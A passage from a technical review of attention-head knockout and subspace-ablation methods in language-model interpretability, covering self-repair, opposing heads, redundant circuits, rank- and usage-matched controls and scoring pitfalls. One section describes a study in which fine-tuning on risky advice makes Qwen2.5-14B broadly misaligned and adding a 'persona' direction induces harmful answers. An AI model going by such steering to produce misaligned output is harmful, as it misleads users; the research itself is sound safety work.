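The four single drops add up to 0.366. The joint drop is 0.692, which is 1.9 times as large. (A figure caption in the paper gives roughly 0.96 and 0.20 for the intact model and the joint removal at the same stage of training, so the exact values need some caution.)

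Part of the excess could come from the accuracy scale, since a model that favours the right answer by a wide margin can lose some of that margin without making many more mistakes. Converting each accuracy $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, partly corrects for this. On that scale, the drops from the single knockouts add up to 2.09 and the drop from the joint knockout is 3.41, still 1.6 times as large. The four heads cannot be compensating for each other directly, because they are in the same layer. Presumably the later layers still work with a weaker signal about the code word, but fail when nearly all of it is gone.

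Removing the four control heads raised the model's general prediction loss from 1.706 to 1.802, almost as much as removing the chosen four, which raised it to 1.823. But removing the control heads had no effect on the model's ability to find the code word, so general damage can't explain the result. Xu reports just one further random set from that layer at this stage, although the 12 remaining heads allow 495 different groups of four.

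The score Xu labels "probe" is the model's accuracy at producing the right code word over 2,000 test texts, so it measures behaviour. It isn't a linear probe, and the experiment doesn't test whether the code word could still be read from the internal activity after the four heads were knocked out.

Xu trained the same model five more times from different random starting points, and different heads stood out each time, mostly in the last three of its eight layers. In one of these models, removing four such late heads lowered accuracy from 0.526 to 0.273. Removing first-layer heads 3, 6, 14 and 15, which mattered in the original model, lowered it to 0.251. Xu concludes that both groups take part in the task there. This seems premature, because the randomly chosen control heads came only from the late layers, where removing them had almost no effect. Removing any four first-layer heads might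 have done as much damage in that model. Heads in separately trained models also aren't related just because they have the same number.

### Heads that work against the rest of their group

A group of heads can also seem unimportant because their effects offset each other. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026), a preprint, reports that some heads that respond to the examples in a prompt support the right answer, while others suppress it. Wang calls the first kind writers and the second kind cancellers.

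Each prompt contains four labelled pairs of digits and a fifth pair to label, as in "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,", where the hidden rule is that a sum above 7 gets an A. One family of rules compares the digits or their sum with a threshold, or tests whether the two digits are equal. The other tests whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Wang looked for heads whose direct contribution to the answer depended on the example labels, then changed the rule while keeping the final pair the same, to see which way each head shifted the answer. Wang classified heads as writers 54 times and as cancellers 27 times across both rule families and three Pythia models.

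Wang then zeroed each group on 500 new prompts. The middle columns below show the change in $\log p(\text{right label}) - \log p(\text{wrong label})$, averaged over the prompts.

| Model and rules | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, comparison | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| 1B, comparison | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% |
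| 1.4B, comparison | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| 410M, divisibility | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% |
| 1B, divisibility | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| 1.4B, divisibility | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% |

In the first row, the 14 heads matter for the answer, but their effects cancel, so removing them all at once would suggest that they don't. The cancellation partly depends on the method, because with mean ablation the joint effect in that row is −0.17.

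Zeroing both groups together has an effect close to the sum of their separate effects, within 0.09 in every row. So any self-repair in these models doesn't make the effect of removing one group depend much on whether the other is present. Under mean ablation the sums fit less well, with gaps of up to 0.17.

The accuracy gains are harder to interpret because the intact models barely do the task and the two labels are probably not equally common. If the digits are drawn evenly and the four divisibility rules are equally frequent, a model that always gave the more common label would score about 71%, well above all three intact models. Always giving the less common label would score about 29%, and the 1B model without its writers scored 31.2%. Some of these knockouts may therefore mainly make the model favour one label. The classification of individual heads is less affected by this problem because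 it compares prompts that differ in the rule.

Whether a head is a canceller also depends on the task. On antonyms, removing the first row's cancellers lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56, so the same heads support the answer on that task.

The function-vector score of Todd and colleagues has a sign, so heads that suppress the right answer should rank low, at least for the tasks used in scoring. Wang didn't select heads with this score, and RSA doesn't screen out suppressing heads, so a group of concept heads may include some that support the answer and some that suppress it. The loss of up to 20.7 points after removing concept heads in the 17-model sweep could be the net result of larger opposing effects.

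### Several sets that may each be enough

A model may also have more than one way to do a task. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) looks for these alternatives by learning which heads a model can do without. Each head gets a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output before the output projection. With the model itself frozen, the researchers adjust all the gates together to minimise

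$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log p(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the right answer and $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the logistic function, clipped to keep it finite. The first term rewards good predictions. The second pushes gates open if $\lambda$ is positive and closed if it is negative.

Nam and colleagues fitted the gates twice from the same starting point, once with pressure to open and once with pressure to close. A head is facilitating if its gate stays open under pressure to close, interfering if its gate stays closed under pressure to open, and irrelevant if its gate follows the pressure both times. They repeated the fitting ten times with different random seeds, for three kinds of task and four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the share of heads that counted as facilitating.

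| Task | 1B model, all ten runs | 1B model, at least one run | 8B model, all ten runs | 8B model, at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| syntax | 1.2% | 72.1% | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| common sense | 3.9% | 56.6% | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| mathematics | 38.3% | 81.1% | 25.3% | 75.0% |

For syntax, 25.6% of the heads were facilitating in a run on average. The share that were facilitating in at least one run would also be about a quarter if every run had found the same heads, and about 95% if each run had picked a quarter of the heads at random. The actual share was between 68% and 73% in the four models, so the runs overlap more than they would by chance but are far from finding one fixed circuit. The set of heads found consistently across runs is larger for mathematics.

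Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sufficient sets of heads with little overlap, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Redundancy could explain this, but some of the variation between sets may be noise from fitting hundreds of gates. The gate values also apply to a model with many heads turned down at once, which may not work like the intact model.

If the conclusion is right, a knockout can fail to find heads that the model uses. Suppose heads 1 and 2 are enough for a task, and heads 3 and 4 are also enough. Removing either pair alone has no effect. Concept heads might be a backup circuit, which would be a special case where the model normally relies on only one of the sets.

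### Moving a head's output to another prompt

A head can be necessary for a task and contain readable information about it without carrying that information in a form the model can use elsewhere. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The prompts covered five kinds of computation, with 25 items each: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates, and times.

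Quirke zeroed heads one at a time to find those whose removal hurt performance on one kind of prompt more than any other, then combined them into groups of up to five. Adding factual questions as a sixth kind gave 18 combinations of model and prompt type. Removing the top five heads caused clearly selective damage in 13 combinations. In two others the damage spread to other prompts, and the remaining three failed the test. Simple classifiers could distinguish the kinds of prompt using the selected heads' outputs, with accuracies between 0.76 and 0.93.

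The transfer test works as follows. Suppose a head carries the instruction "add". Taking its output from a prompt that adds two clock times and putting it into a matching prompt that subtracts them should then make the model more likely to give the sum. Quirke compared such patches with several controls:

- a source prompt that asks for the same computation as the target in different words
- a source prompt that has the same answer but needs a different computation
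- a random change of matching size
- the target prompt's own output, which should change nothing

The clock-time results in Qwen show why the controls matter. Removing the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. Restoring the leading head's normal output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Patching that head from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the sum by 1.209, but the same-computation control raised it by 1.338. The patch therefore seems to have changed the model's scores in general rather than transferred an instruction to add.

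Quirke ran the full test in "roughly 8" of the 15 combinations of model and computation and found no clean transfer. The main results list eight heads or groups that were selectively necessary and readable, and that repaired at least 70% of the damage when restored over the prompt. All eight failed the test, five because the patch had almost no effect or moved the answer in the wrong direction, and three because the controls had comparable effects. The eight come from only five combinations of model and task, so they are not eight independent failures.

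Failure to find transfer could also mean that the method can't detect it. Quirke checked this by adding a known function vector to Qwen's residual stream. The success rate rose from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task unclear, but stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task. The head tests resembled the second case, since every target prompt specified a different computation. In a small model trained from scratch, a comparable intervention did override the prompt, raising success from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the best random control. But this worked in only one of three training runs, because the other two models never formed a strong enough signal to move. Quirke therefore doesn't rule out that the heads carry a portable instruction.

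The concept-copying heads that Feucht and colleagues patched between translation prompts pass a test of this kind, but moving the meaning of a word may be easier than overriding an instruction. Quirke's result is best read as a warning against inferring transfer from necessity, readability and repair, which did not predict it in these cases.

### Whether positive results escape the objection

Most of these mechanisms make heads look less important than they are. Self-repair, missing partners, cancellers and spare routes can all produce a null result even when a head contributes. A defender of knockouts can reply that redundancy explains a null result more easily than it explains a large and specific loss. Xu's four heads are a good example. Removing them caused a 69-point loss, while removing four of their neighbours caused none, so the model clearly depended on something in that group.

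The reply works for one loss on one measure. A double dissociation also depends on what each group spares, and this is where repair can mislead. Let $\rho$ be the share of a group's contribution that the rest of the model restores, so that $L = (1-\rho)D$. Suppose groups A and B both contribute 10 units to behaviour and 10 units to the representation, each measured in its own unit. The model restores different shares:

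| Group removed | Behaviour restored | Loss in behaviour | Representation restored | Loss in representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 9 | 90% | 1 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 10% | 9 |

The two groups show a perfect double dissociation even though they contribute equally to both measures. This resembles Plaut's network, in which both kinds of word used both damaged sites, except that here the dissociation comes from how well the model compensates for each loss.

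Repair by the model could produce crossed results, but only if it favoured a different measure for each group. If the model repaired answers better than representations for both groups, the results would not cross. McGrath and colleagues found that compensation varies with depth, so the amount of repair could well differ between groups in different layers, but none of these studies has shown that the favoured measure changes too. A crossing is therefore better evidence than a single null result, though it doesn't show that group A plays no part in the representation.

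Redundancy can also make a positive result misleading. In the earlier example, heads 1 and 2 are enough for a task, and so are heads 3 and 4. Removing heads 1 and 3 breaks both routes, so the model fails, even though removing many other pairs would cause no loss. But it would be wrong to call heads 1 and 3 the mechanism for the task, because they never work together. A harmful knockout shows that the group contains at least one head from every route the model could have used, but not that the group is itself a route.

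The method used to find the group of heads also matters. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, a preprint from October 2026, describes a search for heads whose removal makes a model's retelling of Cinderella resemble the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury. A classifier scores each retelling. The search removes more and more heads until the classifier gives the target type of aphasia a probability above 0.5, then restores as many as it can while staying above that threshold. It succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, speaking task and target, and human experts agreed with the classifier's label for 90% of the answers from models with heads removed.

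Restoring any one head from a final set lowers the probability to 0.5 or below, so every knockout in the set is needed to keep it above 0.5, though a single head may only change it from 0.49 to 0.51. The high success rate mostly shows that specific-looking damage is easy to find when the search optimises for it. The sets for different types of aphasia also overlap considerably, which *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* interprets as dense entanglement between language functions.

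Nam and colleagues themselves report the strongest positive result. They tested the instruction-following version of Llama 3.2 3B on six tasks, such as antonyms and plurals. Each task came in two formats, one with ten worked examples and one with a written instruction and a single example. They fitted gates on five tasks to make the model fail in one format and succeed in the other, then tested the gates on the sixth. On the held-out task, accuracy in the suppressed format fell to zero or close to it, while the other format usually retained some accuracy. That accuracy held up well on three of the six tasks when the gates preserved the instruction format, and on four when they preserved the worked-example format.

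Neither general damage nor a lucky choice of heads easily explains the result, because the test used a task that played no part in fitting the gates. But the separation is uneven. For plurals, suppressing instructions lowered accuracy with worked examples from 98% to 92%, while suppressing worked examples lowered accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. Nam and colleagues suggest that the heads for carrying out a task may overlap with those for recognising it. Both outcomes are accuracies, so this result separates two behaviours rather than behaviour from internal representations.

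An experimenter can check whether self-repair has produced a crossing by running each knockout twice, once normally and once with the later heads and feed-forward layers frozen at their outputs from the intact model. For the representation, only the layers between the removed heads and the readout heads need to be frozen. If the crossing appears only in the normal run, it comes from the way the model adapts to the damage. If it appears in both runs, differences in repair did not cause it, although the frozen run leaves out any effect the removed heads have through the layers in between.

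## What it means to match the rank of a random group

Researchers use "rank" in two unrelated senses when they describe a random comparison. In linear algebra, the rank of a knockout is the number of independent directions it removes from the residual stream. In statistics, a rank is a place in an ordered list, as in Kadir and Sonntag's "rank p", the p-value calculated from a chosen group's place among its random groups. A control that matches one kind of rank may not match the other.

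The number of directions matters because removing more of them may do more harm, whatever they carry. If a chosen group writes into 800 directions and the random groups each write into 200, a difference in harm could be due to the number of directions removed.

### How many directions a group of heads can reach

The output slice $W_{O,h}$ of a head has one column for each of the $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers in $z_h$. The head adds a weighted sum of these columns to the stream, so its output always lies in a space of at most $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions. Knocking out the head at one position removes a single vector, but over many prompts the removed vectors can spread through this whole space. The slices of $m$ heads from the same layer have $m \times d_{\text{head}}$ columns between them, and these cannot span more dimensions than the stream has:

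$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\,W_{O,1} \;\cdots\; W_{O,m}\,] \;\le\; \min(m \times d_{\text{head}},\; d_{\text{model}}).$$

The bound on rank depends only on the number of heads. A layer-matched control, which is a random group with the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen group, therefore already matches rank in the sense that it has the same bound in every layer. Huang compared five selected heads in a 144-head model with random heads from anywhere in the model and with random layer-matched heads. With 1,000 random draws, the selected heads had a larger effect than both kinds of control (p = 0.001).

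In Llama 3.1 70B, $d_{\text{head}}$ is 128 and $d_{\text{model}}$ is 8,192. One head can write into 128 directions, so the 64 heads of a layer can write into 64 × 128 = 8,192, the width of the residual stream. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* knocked out 130 repetition heads in this model, which gives a total of 130 × 128 = 16,640, about twice as many directions as the stream holds. A whole-model total is therefore useless for matching, because any 64 heads already reach the cap of 8,192. A random group of 64 heads and one of 5,000 would both count as matched to the 130.

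The bound does constrain the comparison within layers. The 130 heads lie in 20 layers, an average of 6.5 per layer, so in an average layer they can reach 832 directions, a tenth of the stream. The same number of heads spread evenly over all 80 layers could reach only 208 directions in each.

Matching layer by layer becomes difficult when the chosen group is large. *Thought Anchors* (2025) removed up to 512 heads, about 27% of the total, from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. It chose the heads with the most sharply peaked attention and compared them with equal numbers of random heads from the same layers. In some late layers, more than half the heads were chosen. If 60% of a layer's heads are chosen, only 40% are left for the control, so a third of an equally large control group must overlap with the chosen heads. In these layers, *Thought Anchors* used the heads with the least peaked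 attention as the control, which kept the rank bound equal but meant the control was no longer random.

### Nominal and effective rank

The bound counts the directions that a group could use. This nominal rank gives equal weight to a direction that carries nearly all of the output and one that carries almost none, whereas effective rank takes the amounts into account. To compute it, let

$$r_S = \sum_{h \in S} W_{O,h}\, z_h$$

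be the vector that a knockout of group $S$ removes in one layer at one position. Collect these vectors over many prompts, average the products $r_S r_S^\top$, and find the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the resulting matrix. Each eigenvalue is the average squared length that the group writes along one principal direction. A common measure of effective rank is the participation ratio,

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

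which equals $k$ when $k$ directions carry equal amounts and approaches 1 when one direction dominates. Suppose four directions carry 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% of the squared length. The nominal rank is 4 and the participation ratio is 2.8. Another common measure, the exponential of the entropy of these shares, gives 3.2, so a study needs to say which formula it uses. For a single head, the gap can be much larger. If one direction carries 80% and the other 127 share the rest equally, the participation ratio is 1.6 and the nominal rank is 128.

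This calculation suits zero ablation. Mean ablation requires first subtracting the group's average output, because that average stays in the model. The sample also has to be large, since 100 removed vectors cannot have an effective rank above 100.

Heads chosen by a score may well have a lower effective rank than random ones, because they tend to behave alike. In Llama 3.1 70B, as in many recent models, several heads share one value matrix. If eight such heads attend to the same positions with the same weights, they have the same vector $z$. Their joint output is then $\left(\sum_h W_{O,h}\right) z$, which spans at most 128 dimensions instead of 1,024. Knocking out eight random heads from that layer would probably remove many more directions, even though their nominal rank is the same.

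Equal nominal rank doesn't make groups of heads interchangeable. Das's audio experiments show this through the wide spread among layer-matched random groups, which larger groups did not reliably narrow. In Ultravox, the gap between the best and worst random groups fell by more than half, to 26 percentage points, with 71 heads instead of 29, but in Qwen2-Audio it grew to 16 points with 66 heads instead of 34.

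### Equal rank is not equal use

The term "rank-matched" comes from experiments that remove a subspace from the residual stream, instead of a set of heads. Head studies more often describe their controls as layer-matched. A subspace consists of all combinations of $k$ chosen directions. If the columns of $Q$ are $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1, the experimenter replaces each residual vector $h$ with

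$$h' = h - QQ^\top h .$$

This erases everything in those directions, whichever component wrote it, whereas after a head knockout the other heads and layers can still write to them.

The usual control removes a random subspace with the same $k$. How much this takes away follows from a short argument. Let $P = QQ^\top$ for a random subspace of a $d$-dimensional stream. No direction is more likely than another, so the average of $P$ must be a multiple of the identity matrix, $cI$. The diagonal of $P$ always adds up to $k$ and that of $cI$ to $cd$, so $c = k/d$ and

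$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert P h \rVert^2 = h^\top \mathbb{E}[P]\, h = \frac{k}{d}\,\lVert h \rVert^2 .$$

When $k$ is small, a random subspace therefore captures very little of the model's activity. A chosen subspace may capture far more, because researchers usually look for directions along which the activations vary.

This problem affects a result from Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one subject can make it give harmful answers about others. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read the same responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The main differences between the two sets of residual vectors gave up to four "persona" directions in each of three layers. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on risky financial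 advice cut the share of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same rank cut it only to 27.5%.

The control shows that whether the removal procedure prevents misalignment depends on what it removes, but the control was very likely to pass. In a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions, four random directions capture on average 0.08% of a vector's squared length. Nadaf had checked that the model's activity along at least one persona direction was typically 5% or more of the usual length of a residual vector, which is 0.25% or more of its squared length. That direction alone captures at least about three times as much as the whole random subspace. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate "this direction in particular" from "a direction the model measurably uses". Nadaf also drew only one random subspace and reused it in three training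 runs.

Another of Nadaf's tests partly addresses the problem. The persona directions overlap with a direction that represents the model's default assistant character, which the model presumably uses heavily. Nadaf took this overlap out of the persona directions, and removing what remained still reduced misalignment to 0.0%. Damage to the assistant character is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the model may rely as heavily on other directions. Nadaf had extracted subspaces for writing style and topic by the same method, and removing one of those during fine-tuning would have been a harder test than removing a random subspace.

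An intervention's size is easier to match when the experimenter adds a vector instead of removing one. The experimenter chooses the length of an added vector, but how much a removal takes away depends on the model's activations in that direction. Nadaf added the leading persona direction to the original model, without fine-tuning, and up to 45.4% of its answers became broadly misaligned. A random vector of the same length produced no broadly misaligned answers at that strength.

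### Directions from a second model

Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained small transformers with a 128-dimensional residual stream to do arithmetic modulo 113 in two invented languages that share no tokens. For each language, they averaged the residual vectors of all problems with the same answer and took the eight directions along which these averages vary most. They then removed one language's eight directions while the model solved problems in the other. As controls, they used five random subspaces for each model and eight directions taken from a separately trained model that had learned the same tasks.

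The table shows the average loss of accuracy on addition, in percentage points, across 20 models after removal at the end of the network. The columns give the operations the models had learned.

| Eight directions removed | Addition only | Addition and subtraction | Addition and maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| from the same language | 99.2 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| from the other language | 98.9 | 93.5 | 97.9 |
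| from a separately trained model | 0.1 | 0.9 | 22.9 |
| at random | 0.1 | 0.7 | 23.4 |

The independent-model control is a good idea because it tests whether any directions found by this procedure would do damage. But it adds little as a check on whether the model uses the directions, because another model's subspace is practically random in the model under test and does practically the same damage as a random one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces of separately trained addition-only models overlap by 0.216, and random subspaces overlap by 0.211.

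The last column shows that rank does little to determine harm. Removing eight random directions out of 128 lowers the score by 0.1 points in models that learned only addition and by 23 points in models that also learned to find the larger of two numbers. In the addition-only models, removing just two of the other language's directions lowers the score by 56 points.

### Building a usage-matched control

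A usage-matched control removes as many directions as the chosen intervention and also as much of the model's activity. For a subspace, the second quantity is the share of squared length that it catches,

$$s = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Q^\top h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h \rVert^2} .$$

Random directions from the whole stream will rarely capture a share far above $k/d$, so the experimenter has to draw them from the part where activity is concentrated. If the top $n$ principal directions capture a share $S_n$ of the squared length, a random $k$-dimensional subspace within them captures $k S_n / n$ on average. The experimenter chooses $n$ so that this average equals the target share $s$, draws many subspaces, and keeps those whose measured share is close to $s$. With $k = 4$, $n = 256$ and $S_n = 0.9$, the average share is 1.4%, which is 18 times the average for four random directions from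 the whole of a 5,120-dimensional stream.

*Seen but Unsaid* (2026), a study of how vision-language models compare two images, partly does this. Its random steering controls are ten directions drawn from the top 256 principal components of the activations.

For heads, the quantity to match is $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert r_S \rVert^2$, the average squared length of what the group writes in a layer. Summing the heads' separate squared lengths can give the wrong value, because two heads may write in opposite directions and partly cancel. An experimenter could draw random groups with the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen group, measure $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert r_S \rVert^2$ and the effective rank on the same prompts, and keep the groups that are within, say, 10% of the chosen group on both.

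Existing controls only partly match heads on use. Dahiya and Blondin included the size of each head's output among their six features. Kadir and Sonntag matched attention to images, but a head can attend strongly to an image and still write very little to the residual stream. Matching on attention may also leave the groups with different numbers of parameters. *Seen but Unsaid* retrained selected heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and compared them with heads from any layer that paid similar attention from one image to the other. Because the comparison heads were more scattered, retraining them involved 1.96 to 2.75 million parameters, compared with 1.68 million for the selected heads.

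Squared length is an imperfect measure of use because it shows how much a model writes in a direction, not how strongly later layers respond to it. A usage-matched control can also be too severe. If a few directions carry most of the activity and every task depends on them, removing them breaks the model. Removing a chosen subspace with a specific role would look harmless by comparison.

### Matching by place in a list

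In *DV-Lens*, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026) matched their control on rank in the other sense, position in a sorted list. They edited single columns of weight matrices, units much smaller than heads, to suppress an answer, promote a different one, or do both. After one such edit, Llama 3.2 3B described the astronomer William Herschel as an expert in biology and genetics. For the control, they sorted the columns of each matrix by length. For each edited column, they picked another whose position was within 5% of the original's and changed it by the same amount in a random direction. Across 21 models, the original edits succeeded in 30.8% of cases on average and the control edits in 3.1%.

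A column's place in this order is unrelated to the number of directions that an edit affects. To suppress or promote an answer, Cui and colleagues move every selected column in a matrix along the same direction. The change to the matrix therefore has rank 1 in the linear-algebra sense, however many columns they move.

Columns matched by place can also differ in length. Neighbours in the middle of the order usually have nearly the same length, but the longest column may be much longer than others in the top 5%. Cui and colleagues therefore rescaled the control edits to the same size as the chosen ones. A more serious limitation is that the control changes both the columns and the direction of the edit, so the gap of 27.7 points doesn't show how much the choice of columns contributed. The control was also a single random draw, which Cui and colleagues caution does not measure the variation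 between draws.

### When equal rank and equal damage conflict

An experimenter might want random groups that match the chosen heads on both rank and total damage. This is usually impossible. Let $\bar L$ be the average loss from random groups with the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen group $S$. If these groups also match on damage, then $\bar L = L(S)$, and so

$$\Delta = L(S) - \bar L = 0 .$$

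Random groups of equal nominal rank therefore do equal damage on average only if the chosen heads are no more harmful than random ones.

Matching on damage usually means changing the number of heads, which changes the rank. In Llama 3.1 70B, the rank summed over layers is at most 3,200 for the 25 random heads and 16,640 for the 130 repetition heads. When the chosen intervention is unusually harmful, the random one needs the higher rank. In the models that Riemenschneider and Frank trained, removing eight chosen directions destroys nearly all accuracy, while a random subspace would need 64 of the 128 directions to remove even half of the squared length on average.

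One way round this is to draw thousands of random groups with the right number of heads per layer and keep the few that do the same damage as the chosen heads. But these few are not typical of random groups. If the chosen heads do more damage than 99% of random groups, any group that matches them comes from the most damaging 1% and may do its damage through the same mechanism.

A simpler approach is to use two sets of random groups, one with the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen group and one with the same total damage. If the concept becomes harder to read after removing the chosen heads than after removing groups from either set, neither the nominal number of directions nor the total damage is enough to explain the result. A difference in how the heads use those directions still might explain it.

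## Whether the knockout and its score measure the chosen heads

Comparing a chosen group with random ones is only useful if the knockout removes the intended heads and the score can detect the loss. Huang checked both in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The main task was copying, with 200 prompts that each contained four common words, a full stop and the first three words again. The correct continuation was the fourth word. The unrelated task was adding two numbers between 1 and 20, also with 200 prompts.

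### Zeroing the wrong numbers

Researchers usually write a knockout as a hook, a short function that runs at a chosen point in the model and changes the numbers there. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads outputs 64 numbers at each position, and these are joined into 768. The first 64 belong to the first head only before the output projection. The attention block's output, an obvious place for the hook, comes after the projection and also has 768 numbers, so code that zeroes the first 64 there runs without an error but doesn't knock out the first head.

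Take two heads that each produce one number, and a residual stream with two channels:

$$W_O = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad z = \begin{bmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_O z = \underbrace{\begin{bmatrix} 2 \\ 6 \end{bmatrix}}_{\text{head 1}} + \underbrace{\begin{bmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}}_{\text{head 2}} = \begin{bmatrix} 4 \\ 7 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Setting $z_1$ to zero before the projection leaves $(2, 1)$, which is what head 2 wrote. Zeroing the first channel after the projection leaves $(0, 7)$. This removes 4 from the first channel, including the 2 that head 2 wrote, and keeps the 6 that head 1 wrote to the second channel. The two methods agree only if each head writes only to its own channels, and nothing in training pushes a model towards that.

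Across the 144 heads, the effects from the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and the two top-five lists had no head in common. The effects differed by 0.067 in log-probability on average, more than twice the average effect of correctly removing a random head (0.029). Huang found the same problem in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads, where the correlation was 0.001 and the top-five lists again did not overlap. Faulty code of this kind still produces a ranking and damages the model, so the results may look normal.

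The mistake is easy to catch with tests like Huang's, which check that the knockout changes only the chosen head's slice of the projection's input and that removing the hook restores the model's original output exactly.

### Accuracy at the floor and at the ceiling

GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of the copying prompts right and none of the additions. Its accuracy on addition cannot fall further, so accuracy cannot show whether a knockout harms addition. Accuracy on copying can fall, but the model can lose a good deal of confidence before that happens. The average log-probability of the right word is −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.44. Removing one of the five most important heads lowers the log-probability by 0.41 on average, which reduces the probability to about 0.29. The model still gets the prompt right if no other word has a probability above 0.29.

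A saturated score can hide damage to behaviour and so create the appearance of one half of a double dissociation. For example, if removing a group of heads lowers concept RSA but leaves accuracy at 99%, the behaviour looks spared, although the negative log-probability of the right answers may have risen by a third or more.

Huang recommends log-probability because it still registers changes when a model almost always succeeds or almost always fails. But when the model almost always fails, log-probability may no longer measure the task. The average log-probability of the right sum is −7.44, or about 1 in 1,700, while a model that guessed evenly among the 39 possible sums would give it 1 in 39. A knockout that lowers such a small probability may only have made the model less likely to output a number at all. Whichever score is used, a task the model does moderately well is a better control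 than one it cannot do.

### Choosing heads on one set of prompts and testing them on another

A head's measured effect is its true effect plus noise from the particular prompts. The heads ranked highest tend to be ones whose noise was positive, so their effects look too large on the prompts used to rank them.

Picking groups after seeing the results can produce a double dissociation by chance, and so can picking single heads. Imagine 144 heads that affect neither accuracy nor the representation. On one batch of prompts, each head's measured effect on each measure is independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. An experimenter who wants "behaviour heads" picks the five with the largest harm to accuracy minus harm to the representation. The difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, and the top five of 144 draws lie about 2.2 standard deviations above the average, so

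$$\overline{\text{harm to accuracy}} - \overline{\text{harm to representation}} \approx 2.2 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 3.1 .$$

By symmetry, each measure contributes half of this. The chosen heads appear to harm accuracy and improve the representation, each by about 1.5. The five heads at the bottom of the same list show the reverse. On new prompts, both effects average zero.

Huang avoided this by choosing the five heads on 100 copying prompts and measuring their effect on the other 100. Splitting the prompts made little difference here, because the two halves ranked the 144 heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.974. On the held-out half, knocking out the five heads lowered log-probability by 0.412 on average. The average drop was 0.029 for 1,000 random draws of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 layer-matched draws, and no draw of either kind reached 0.412. The held-out drop on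 DistilGPT2 was also clearly larger, at 0.586 against 0.080 for random draws and 0.054 for layer-matched draws.

These 2,000 comparisons needed no extra runs of the model, because Huang had already removed each head on its own and each draw averages five of those single effects. The whole analysis took about 200 seconds on a laptop processor. But it never removed five heads together. Because heads can compensate for each other, removing five at once could have a much larger or smaller effect than the single effects suggest. The result therefore applies to five individually important heads, and a study of head groups would have to remove all the heads in each random group at once.

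Held-out prompts from the same template also can't show that the heads matter for copying in other forms. That takes a second dataset.

### Damage to an unrelated task

Knocking out the chosen heads can harm the target task more than knocking out random heads, even if the chosen heads are not specific to that task. Four of Huang's five heads are in the first two layers, where a knockout can disturb almost all later computation, so Huang subtracted the average harm to addition from the average harm to copying. The difference was 0.139, which implies that removing these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by about 0.27, two-thirds of the harm to copying.

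| | GPT-2 small, 200 prompts per task | GPT-2 small, 500 prompts per task | DistilGPT2, 200 prompts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to copying minus harm to addition | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.492 |
| p-value against random heads | 0.078 | 0.274 | 0.001 |

The first analysis gave suggestive evidence of specificity, but this largely disappeared when Huang reran the analysis once with more prompts, having committed in advance to reporting the outcome. The selected heads still affected copying more than random heads did (p = 0.001). In DistilGPT2, the selected heads passed the specificity test easily. But neither model can add, so the specificity results in both depend on log-probabilities at the floor. Huang claims only that the heads have an effect beyond matched controls, not that they carry out copying.

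There is a more direct way to ask about specificity, which is to hold the task fixed and change the heads. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this with circuits made of heads and whole feed-forward blocks, for six tasks and five models. For each prompt they took the 10% of components with the highest estimated importance, and a task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared for at least half of 1,000 prompts. They then zeroed circuits and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap over a set of tasks $T$ is

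$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{|T|-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B .$$

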